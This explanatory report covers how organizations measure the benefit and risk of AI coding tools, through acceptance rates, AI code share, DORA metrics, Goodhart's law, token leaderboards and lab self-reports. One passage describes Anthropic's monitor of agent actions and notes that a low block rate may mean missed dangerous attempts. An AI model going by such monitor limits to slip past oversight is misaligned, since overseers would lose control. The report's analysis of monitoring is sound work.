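# Measuring whether an organization's AI use is safe and effective

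## What an organization needs to know about its AI use

Measuring AI use means quantifying what an organization gains from its AI tools and what those tools put at risk. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where AI spread early and almost every step of the work leaves a record. Programmers use coding assistants, which suggest code while a person writes it, and coding agents, which take a task and write, run and edit code by themselves. Both produce data on how many people use them, how many suggestions those people accept, and how many tokens the tools consume. A token is the unit of text that suppliers use to meter and bill AI. Collecting these numbers is much easier than finding out whether the software got better.

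The ride-hailing company Uber ran into this difficulty in 2026. It had urged its engineers to use AI coding tools, ranked teams by total use on an internal leaderboard, and spent its whole annual budget for the tools in four months, according to Angelo's *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (2026). In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet connect the growing use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with more useful features for customers. By late August, weekly users of Uber's agent tools had grown sevenfold since February and weekly requests 9.4-fold, and Uber attributed more than 70% of its pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) to agents.

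Uber's engineers, meanwhile, treated total AI spending as the product of six factors: the number of users, sessions per user, turns per session, model requests per turn, tokens per request, and the price per token. By working on these factors, they kept total spending roughly level from April. With the AI model held constant, a thousand requests cost almost 34% less than at the peak. But all six factors measure consumption, not the features customers used or the faults that reached them, so a company could know every factor exactly and still be unable to answer Macdonald.

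Other firms seem to be in a similar position. DZone's *AI Solved Coding. Now Comes the Measurement Problem* cites an August 2026 survey in which 90% of engineering leaders said they could report AI's impact to executives or the board, but only 45% said they could trace AI activity to the code changes it produced. Qodo, which published the survey, sells tools for checking code, and the sample was 300 leaders at US organizations where AI already did meaningful work. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

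### Effective and safe

AI use is effective if it yields more useful work for the cost. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity in software development as value produced divided by money spent. Speed is only one component of that ratio, since a team can deliver the wrong thing faster. Speed is also hard to measure, because features and bugs vary in size and developers are notoriously bad at estimating how long a job will take. Shore therefore sees no objective way to tell which of two teams is faster.

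AI use is safe if people and tests catch errors before they do harm. Safety is separate from effectiveness, and a firm can do well on one and badly on the other. It might double its output of features that customers want but also have more outages. Or its engineers might check every line thoroughly enough to stop all the errors, but spend all the time the AI saved on checking. Macdonald's complaint was about effectiveness. Even if he could have pointed to 25% more useful features, he would still have known nothing about the faults that shipped with them.

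### The path of a change

The stage at which someone counts a code change matters a great deal. A developer or an agent writes code and saves it as a commit, a reversible change to the codebase. One or more commits go into a pull request. Automated tests run on the pull request, and a reviewer, usually a colleague, reads it and approves it or sends it back. The team then merges the change into the main code and releases, or deploys, it to production, the live system that customers use.

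| Stage | What happens | Measures taken there |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A person or agent produces code | Active users, tokens, acceptance rate (share of AI suggestions that people accept) |
| Commit | The author saves the change | Lines added, number of commits, AI-written code share |
| Pull request | The author submits changes for review | Number of pull requests |
| Review | Tests and reviewers check the changes | Review time, comments, share sent back for revision |
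| Release | The team deploys the changes | Deployment frequency, time from commit to production |
| Use in production | Customers depend on the result | Failed changes, recovery time, incidents, defects, use of features |

Numbers from the top of the table are available sooner and cost less to collect, but they are further from anything a customer would notice. Chen and Stratton (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that extra code may contain errors, and even sound code may never reach production. They therefore use a measure near the bottom of the table, counting the tasks that firms close in Jira, a work-tracking program, once the code for those tasks is live. Even a closed task shows only that something shipped, not that customers wanted it.

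### Proxies, outcomes and early signals

A proxy measure is a number that is easy to collect and stands in for what an organization cares about, such as the number of pull requests as a proxy for useful software. An outcome measure records what the organization cares about directly, such as defects, incidents, working releases, or the number of customers who lost data last month.

Measures also differ in timing. An early signal changes before harm occurs, while a count records harm afterward. For example, an organization might notice that reviewers have started approving long pull requests within a minute, which is an early signal, and later count the outage that follows. Counts of harm are solid evidence, but they come late, and serious incidents are rare enough that a small firm can learn very little from a quarter without one. Early signals are nearly always proxies, because the harm has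 not happened yet, so somebody has to check that harm actually tends to follow them.

For safety, an organization most needs to know early how its people treat incorrect AI output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An organization should count accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance only if a reasonable check would have caught the mistake. Otherwise, it would blame reviewers for errors nobody could have seen.

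To detect over-reliance on AI, an organization needs to know how often people accept its wrong suggestions, not just how often they agree with it. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 90 of them right. One developer accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones, and rejects 10 that were right. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, so the rate doesn't show that the second developer let in ten mistakes. To tell the two apart, someone must know which suggestions were wrong. Researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad AI output separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. An organization can get the same information by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in work to see whether reviewers catch them. Asking people how much they trust the AI is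 a poor substitute because, as Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent studies, measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Two established frameworks

Software teams had measurement frameworks before AI tools arrived. *Choosing measurement frameworks to fit your organizational goals* (D'Angelo, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework as a way to break a broad topic into distinct, measurable concepts. Two frameworks recur throughout the research on AI and software.

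DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud, uses five measures of software delivery. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines them as follows:

- Deployment frequency: the number of deployments in a period, or the time between them.
- Change lead time: the time from commit to deployment in production.
- Failed deployment recovery time: how long a team needs to get the service working again after a failed deployment that it must deal with at once.
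- Change failure rate, which DORA calls change fail rate: the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, most likely a rollback or an urgent fix.
- Deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production.

DORA treats frequency, lead time and recovery time as signs of throughput, and failure rate and rework rate as signs of instability. An organization needs both groups, because with throughput alone it would miss the pattern Harvey reports for AI adoption in *DORA 2025*, which is higher throughput but often less stability. Harvey calls these measures lagging indicators of a team's development practices and leading indicators of how well the organization will perform. To anticipate problems in the delivery measures themselves, Harvey suggests watching earlier signs, such as how long code reviews take or how good the tests are.

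The definitions of DORA's metrics have changed, which matters to anyone comparing a team's record before and after it adopted AI. According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), until 2023 recovery time also covered outages with outside causes, such as a data-centre failure, but since then it has covered only failures caused by a change to the software. DORA's researchers added the rework rate in 2024, after concluding that the change failure rate had been serving as a proxy for rework, the effort spent correcting or replacing work already delivered.

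The failure rate also misses some problems that AI could make worse. It covers only failures that demand immediate intervention, so it leaves out a wrong calculation that nobody notices for a month. Because it is a ratio, it can also hold steady while the number of failures grows. A team that goes from 100 deployments a month to 300 at a steady 5% failure rate goes from 5 failures to 15, so its customers face three times as many. Harvey advises applying the measures to one application at a time and warns against blending them across teams. A company-wide average can hide one badly deteriorating service among many healthy ones.

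Forsgren, Storey and colleagues proposed SPACE in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* in 2021, before coding assistants were in general use. It covers more than delivery. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being; performance; activity; communication and collaboration; and efficiency and flow. Performance means outcomes, at its simplest whether the code reliably did what it was supposed to do. Activity means counts of actions or outputs, such as commits, pull requests and code reviews. Forsgren and colleagues point out that activity can rise because developers have better tools or because they are working long hours to make up for bad planning. When many developers began working from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, some activity counts went up while some of the developers doing that work were close to burnout.

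"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends measuring at least three of its five dimensions and including at least one measure of how people perceive their work. A dashboard of commits, pull requests and coding time covers only one dimension, activity. Coding agents make that dashboard even less informative, because a commit no longer implies that a person spent time on it.

### Goodhart's law

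The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on auditing British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A proxy can mislead because it never tracked the outcome, even if nobody made it a target. Token counts are a plausible example, since an agent that keeps retrying a failing test without progress uses more tokens than one that fixes the fault at the first attempt. Other proxies work until somebody attaches a reward to them. Goodhart's law describes this second problem, though people often invoke it for any misleading number. The number of pull requests may track the amount of finished work fairly well in a team that nobody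 ranks, but once it affects bonuses, developers have a reason to split one change into five.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, divides the failures more finely into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In the regressional case, the proxy differs from the goal in ways that matter. In the extremal case, the proxy tracks the goal over the normal range but not at the extremes. In the causal case, the proxy does not cause the goal, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. For instance, teams with good automated tests might both use AI heavily and have few outages, but ordering other teams to use AI heavily would not give them good tests. In the adversarial case, people game the proxy, and this is the only type that requires bad faith.

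How much damage a target does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how often very large gaps occur. Intuitively, if huge gaps are fairly common, the highest scores come mostly from the gap rather than from good work. Usage figures for agents may have this problem, since an agent left running overnight can outspend a whole team.

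Delivery measures can also be gamed. Harvey warns that ordering every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year makes gaming more likely. Such an order could also make the failure rate misleadingly low. If a team with 10 failures in 100 deployments adds 100 trivial deployments that cannot fail, its failure rate drops from 10% to 5%, but customers still suffer 10 failures.

Comparing a proxy with defects and incidents, both before anyone gained from it and after the target is introduced, can help an organization tell whether the proxy was always uninformative or was corrupted by the reward. If the proxy never moved with defects and incidents, the organization should drop it. If it used to and no longer does, the reward is the more likely cause. In *Assessing AI Impact*, Shore (2026) takes a further precaution by separating the evaluation of ways of using AI from the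 continuing measurement of people's performance. Developers have much less reason to distort a number that will decide which tool the firm keeps than one that will decide their pay.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Usage logs accurately record what everyone did with a tool, but they don't show what would have happened without it. Code repository records cover later stages of the work, up to merged and sometimes deployed changes, but have the same limitation.

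Surveys are the best way to learn about satisfaction, trust and strain, which leave few traces in a log, but they are a weak way to learn about speed or quality. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that positive effects were reported more often in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. It also counted 187 different markers of productivity, and a single study typically used five. Two studies that both report a gain in "productivity" may therefore have measured different things.

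To learn whether AI caused a change, researchers need a comparison. In a randomized trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, or randomly select the tasks on which people may use it. The people or tasks without the tool form the control group. Developers who choose to use AI may already be faster or more careful than their colleagues, and random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly across both groups. Researchers report the result with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. They usually compute it so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If a trial finds that AI makes work 10% faster, with an interval from 5% slower to 25% faster, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a slowdown or a larger speedup. Trials provide the strongest evidence on cause, but most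 are small and short, so they seldom capture rare outages or a gradual decline in code quality.

Adoption studies follow firms or teams that took up AI at different times. Many use difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change among those who did not adopt from the change among those who did. Say one firm adopts an agent and goes from 100 releases a month to 130, while a similar firm without one goes from 100 to 120. The effect of the agent is then estimated at

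(130 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 10 releases a month,

where a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with 30. The method assumes that without the agent both firms would have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton, who apply it to 718 firms, defend the assumption on the ground that security reviews, legal approval and pilots take longer in some firms than in others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. If firms tend to buy AI just as they begin a big push on their products, the assumption fails and the method credits the AI with the effects of the push.

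Case reports describe in detail how something went wrong or right in one place, sometimes in a single incident. A good one can expose a failure that no dashboard tracked. But case reports don't show how common a problem is. For example, a report of an outage after an AI-written change doesn't show how many such changes caused no trouble, or how often changes written by people fail. Uber's experience is also a case report. It shows that a large and technically capable company can multiply its AI use without being able to trace the benefit to customers, but not how many companies are in the same position.

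## Acceptance rates and the share of code written by AI

Acceptance rate was the first standard measure of a coding assistant. The tool shows a suggestion next to the cursor, and the developer either presses a key to take it or keeps typing. The tool logs both events, so the calculation is simple:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown.

A supplier can measure acceptance rates without anyone judging the code, and can compare this week's model with last week's across all its users. Grading suggestions in advance was much harder, because a suggestion several lines long can have many acceptable versions. Some researchers therefore tracked what real users accepted, assuming that a tool that contributes more code helps more.

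Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tested a version of that assumption in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. All eight worked at GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot. Copilot was then a free preview running on a descendant of GPT-3. In early 2022, the researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage logs. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The average rating served as the productivity score, so the study measured perceived productivity.

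Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive developers felt, at 0.24. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring this one gives about 0.06, so acceptance rate accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues recommended using acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring.

The study also checked whether accepted code was still in the file after 30 seconds, and after two, five and ten minutes, on the reasoning that a developer who accepts a bad suggestion wastes time reading it and then deleting it. All of these persistence measures predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance alone. Acceptance is still a poor measure for an organization that wants working software, because it did not reflect what happened to the code afterward. The study did not measure defects, and ten minutes is too short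 for most of them to surface.

Acceptance rates also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Copilot users accepted more suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, and the rate changed with the time of day. Their average was 27%, compared with a reported 10% for another assistant, IntelliCode Compose. The difference may reflect different kinds of suggestion or a different interface. An accepted one-word completion also counts as much as an accepted forty-line function.

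Coding agents have made acceptance rates harder to use. An agent edits files and runs tests by itself, so there may be no individual suggestion to accept. Organizations can instead count merged pull requests or sessions that needed no correction, but these still measure how often people agree with AI output, so they have the same weakness as acceptance rates.

### Right and wrong suggestions

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions to each of two teams, and 80 of the suggestions to each team are right. Team A accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Team B accepts 80% of both, so it isn't distinguishing right from wrong. Both teams have an acceptance rate of 80%, but Team A accepts 8 wrong suggestions and Team B accepts 16.

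In general, let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *r* the share of right suggestions that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Then

acceptance rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

errors let in per suggestion = (1 − *p*) × *w*.

The acceptance rate counts both correct and wrong suggestions that were accepted. Only the wrong ones are harmful, but a dashboard shows the combined rate. Dividing the rate of wrong accepted suggestions by the acceptance rate gives the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong, which is 10% for Team A and 20% for Team B.

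An organization can learn little from an 80% acceptance rate, even if it knows that its assistant is right 80% of the time. If the team accepted 80 out of 100 suggestions, those 80 could include anywhere from none to all of the 20 wrong ones.

Trends are just as ambiguous. The table follows the two teams through three possible changes.

| Case | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors let in |
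|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A at the start | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 8 |
| Team A gets a better assistant | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85% | 4 |
| Team A checks less carefully | 72 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 85% | 13 |
| Team B at the start | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Team B checks more carefully | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% | 8 |

Team A's acceptance rate rises to 85% whether its assistant improves or its checking gets worse. Team B halves its errors but its acceptance rate falls, so a manager who wanted the rate to go up would treat the improvement as a problem.

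To separate the two rates, someone has to judge a random sample of suggestions. The sample must include rejected suggestions, so the tool has to keep them. Seeding errors is another way to estimate *w*. Both methods take staff time, which is probably why few dashboards include the result.

### Counting AI-written code

Companies increasingly publish the share of their code written by AI, but the figure depends on how they count. Suppose a developer accepts 300 lines from an assistant, soon deletes 150 of them, and types 100 lines by hand. The finished change has 250 lines. The AI share is 60% if the company counts only the lines that remain, and 75% if it counts every line accepted or typed.

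| Counting rule | What counts as AI-written | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted text | Everything the developer accepted, as a share of everything accepted or typed | 300 of 400 lines, or 75% |
| Surviving text | AI lines still present in the finished change | 150 of 250 lines, or 60% |
| Commit tags | Every line in a commit whose label names an AI tool | 100% with a tag, 0% without one |
| Trained classifier | Code that statistically resembles known AI output | About 60% if the classifier makes no mistakes |
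| Self-estimate | Whatever share the developer remembers or guesses | Could be any figure |

Companies that count accepted text may count characters instead of lines, which changes the result again if the AI writes longer lines than people do. The gap between 75% and 60% comes entirely from code churn, which is code that developers change or delete soon after it was written. When companies count accepted text, AI code raises the share even if it is later discarded. The share would still be 75% if the developer had deleted all 300 AI lines and shipped only the 100 typed by hand.

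None of these rules measures how much more code the organization produces. An 80% share could mean that people type a fifth of what they used to and total output is unchanged, or that they type as much as before and AI has increased the total fivefold. A 90% share could likewise mean anything from no increase to a tenfold one. The extra code may also be worth little. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

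### Published shares

Google's figures are the best known. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share of new code generated by AI was 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025, and most recently 75%. Google adds that its engineers review this code, but that wording leaves open whether code an engineer later deleted still counts. Google is also moving from tools that assist developers to agents with more autonomy, so the kind of work being counted has changed. AI use has surely grown, but a tripled share of code doesn't imply a tripled benefit. Google also reported that agents and developers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. This is closer to measuring an outcome, but it covers a single project that Google chose to publicize.

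Other firms count different things. Snap put AI's share of its new code at 65% or more, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta's internal documents set a goal for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A change in which an agent wrote three lines and a person wrote three hundred could count towards Meta's goal, so the two percentages are not comparable. Meta's figure is also a target, and setting a target can also affect how people work.

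Outside researchers can avoid companies' definitions of AI-written code by applying one rule to public code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) does this with a classifier trained to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a Python function (a named block of code). The human examples were functions from 2018, before capable code generators existed. To get matching AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe a human-written function in English and another write a new function from that description. They tested the classifier on functions left out of its training, then applied it to code on GitHub.

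The version of the study published in *Science* estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US contributors around the end of 2024. In the 2025 version, the share was 41% among programmers who had just joined GitHub and 28% among the most experienced. The method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on a company's tagging system. But it covers only public Python code, and its estimates could become less accurate as newer models write differently or as people edit AI code more heavily.

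Surveys give higher figures. Developers surveyed by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, put the share at 42%, and those surveyed by JetBrains, which makes programming software, put it at 47%. Developers can include private code and languages that the classifier did not cover, but they must decide for themselves whether a half-rewritten suggestion counts as AI-written. The surveys are also more recent than the classifier's data, so some of the gap probably reflects growing use. The figures of 29%, 42%, 47% and 75% therefore cannot be treated as a single trend.

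### Anthropic's measures of its own work

AI laboratories are a useful test of code share because they use AI heavily and have published unusually detailed figures on that use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025.

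Anthropic's 80% figure counts only lines that reached production and that its system could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because the system misses some of Claude's lines and the rest includes automatically generated code that no person typed.

Anthropic also reported the volume of code, which the AI-written share doesn't measure. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the count, but agents can produce long code without that incentive.

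Eight times the code need not mean eight times the useful work. If writing code took half of an engineer's time, and an agent cut that time to nothing, the engineer could finish only twice as many tasks. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. An eightfold rise in lines would then need another explanation. The code for each task may be longer, engineers may be taking on jobs they once skipped, or they may be spending less time per line on everything else, including review. Less review per line would matter for safety, but a count of lines does not measure it.

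Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organization METR, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same eightfold figure. Kwa assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025, and applies standard economic models of how researchers divide their effort. The models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about code quality and concision, which is the part outside readers are least able to check.

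#### Evidence on quality

Anthropic did publish some evidence about quality. It defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a second instance of Claude judges that the first clearly completed the task without needing corrections.

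These figures are ambiguous in the same way as an acceptance rate. Staff will correct Claude less if it makes fewer mistakes, but also if they miss more of them. Models improved so much over the period that better output is more likely to be the main cause, but the correction rate alone isn't enough to rule out weaker checking. A judge that reads the session may also miss a fault that appears only in production.

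Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can build on Claude's code. Many employees thought the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

Two other findings measure outcomes more directly. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. This improved a running system, though the engineer's estimate that a person would have needed four years is much less certain. Anthropic also ran its automated Claude reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This supports using AI as an extra check, but a full assessment would also have to count the reviewer's false alarms. *When AI builds itself* does not compare the defect rate of Claude's code with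 that of human code, but it does report that human review has become a bottleneck.

#### The 26% figure

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a broader set of measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The number that drew attention was the share of research and development that Claude leads, as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

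*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model-development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate Claude grader then rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

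Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. This measure is more informative than the share of code written by AI because it covers research tasks as well as typing and takes into account who directed the work. But a threshold can exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below "AI leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. Claude also did both the investigation and the grading, so the figure would be more credible if people independently checked a sample. AI may also lead a task without doing it well.

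The oversight figures bear more directly on safety, but they too need breaking down. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its live monitor blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. A low blocking rate could mean that agents seldom attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most attempts. As with acceptance rates, Anthropic would need to test the monitor on actions known to be dangerous to find out what share it catches.

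#### An outside estimate

METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

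Part of the evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic has three multiples for 2026: eight for lines of code, about four for output (the median estimate of 130 research staff in a March poll), and about two for the pace of model improvement. The ratios between them mean little because they cover different periods and measure different things. Still, the pace of model improvement is the closest of the three to what the company is trying to produce, and its multiple is much smaller than the other two. A firm that assumed its benefits had grown as fast as its code could badly overestimate them.

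The outside estimate has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers. Readers therefore can't reproduce the judgement. Benchmark scores are also a proxy for how useful a model is, though a much closer one than lines of code.

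Small differences in such an estimate can matter if a company attaches a threshold to it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same report. The estimate is so uncertain that 1.97 and 2 are practically the same result, and a plain "not yet" hides that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

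### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

AI writes an even larger share of the code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, than at Anthropic. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the laboratory's internal figures as of September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote parts of the code.

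Measuring autonomy alongside code share is useful because it shows how much human involvement there can be even when AI writes 91.3% of the code. But the number of instructions is only a proxy for that involvement. One long, careful instruction may take more thought than five short ones, and a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will also give few instructions.

Despite that code share, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process of developing a model, rather than single steps such as writing code. The report also found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

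AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but pace is estimated to have doubled at Anthropic and did not change significantly at Google DeepMind. METR made one assessment and Google made the other, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, people probably could not have predicted either result from the share of code written by AI.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also credited it with the faster launch schedule, though *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process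 runs by itself.

The accounts conflict in emphasis, but both could be partly right. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing gains that came after the October assessment. AI could also have helped with many steps without yet measurably changing the overall pace. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it comes from a formal risk assessment, whereas an executive has an interest in presenting recent products as a breakthrough. The four releases alone are weak evidence of faster progress, because the versions differed in how they traded speed against depth, and a laboratory can release versions more often without improving them faster. The 91.3% code share is compatible with either account.

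## Token spend and usage targets

Coding agents use tokens at every step, even when they offer no suggestions to accept. In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies ranked or judged staff by how many tokens they used. Employees' efforts to raise their own counts became known as tokenmaxxing. In a survey reported in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), 58% of respondents said their organization measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% said this was ineffective for gauging real value.

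### What a token count records

A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), and the count includes both the text a model reads and the text it writes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that about 90% of tokens in the coding tool Cursor are input, mostly existing code. Two developers who build the same feature can therefore have very different counts if one works in a much larger codebase. Changing the model or its settings can also change the count substantially, according to Digital Today.

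Token prices can fall while volume rises. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. At half the price and 5.5 times the volume, spending would be about 2.75 times as high.

Token counts and bills don't measure what the tokens achieved, or how long a colleague spent checking the output. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, matched token use to pull requests for about 7,500 developers. Those who used the fewest tokens produced 0.77 pull requests a week and those who used the most produced 2.15, so token counts are somewhat informative about output. But the median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, while developers in the top tenth used about 69 million. The extra tokens also may not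 have caused the extra pull requests, because developers with more work to do would probably use more tokens and produce more pull requests.

### Leaderboards, quotas and budgets

Meta's leaderboard, Claudeonomics, became public on April 6, 2026, when the news site The Information reported on it. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), an employee had built it independently. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

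At the same price, the company's total would be about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimates $900 million at list prices, and possibly upwards of $100 million after discounts. So even an exact token count can leave the cost very uncertain. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the report. Meta said the employee had taken it down and that the company had not asked them to.

Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January, Gergely reports. Some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that had generally written little code, ranked in the top five. By August Microsoft was telling employees to stop maximizing their token use. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* quotes an internal email by Jay Parikh, an executive vice president. Microsoft also switched to a cheaper default model and gave each division a token budget,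 according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*.

Salesforce set a minimum amount that it expected engineers to spend on AI tools. A desktop widget showed engineers their own spending, updated every 15 minutes, alongside that minimum. In one week in April, the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, which Gergely describes as a monthly minimum of $170. A second tool showed what any colleague had spent. Salesforce also set monthly maximums, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button.

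Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards early in 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published in May. Amazon told staff it would not use the token counts in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the counts. In late May the company closed Kirorank, a leaderboard for users of its programming tool Kiro. Amazon said a group of employees had created the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon told staff the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, according to 404 Media.

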